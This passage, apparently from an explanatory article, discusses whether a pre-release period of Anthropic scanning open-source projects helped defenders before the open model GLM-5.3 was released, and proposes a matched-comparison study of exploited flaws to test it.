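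But old methods can do great damage when attackers use them faster than defenders can patch, and Lambert has already withdrawn the word "fine". This view also implies that open models will help defenders who are not on a closed developer's list. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders, but there are no figures comparable to Glasswing's for the flaws people have repaired with it.

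Researchers could partly test whether the preparation period helped by matching the open-source projects that Anthropic scanned before August with similar projects it did not scan, then counting how many flaws attackers exploited in each group after GLM-5.3's release. If the scanned projects had half as many exploited flaws, the period did real good despite the low number of fixes. If there was no difference, either most of the benefit went to companies such as Mozilla that could repair their own code, or the repairs came too late to matter. The matching would have to account for how widely people use each program, because Anthropic chose projects for their importance and attackers also prefer important targets.
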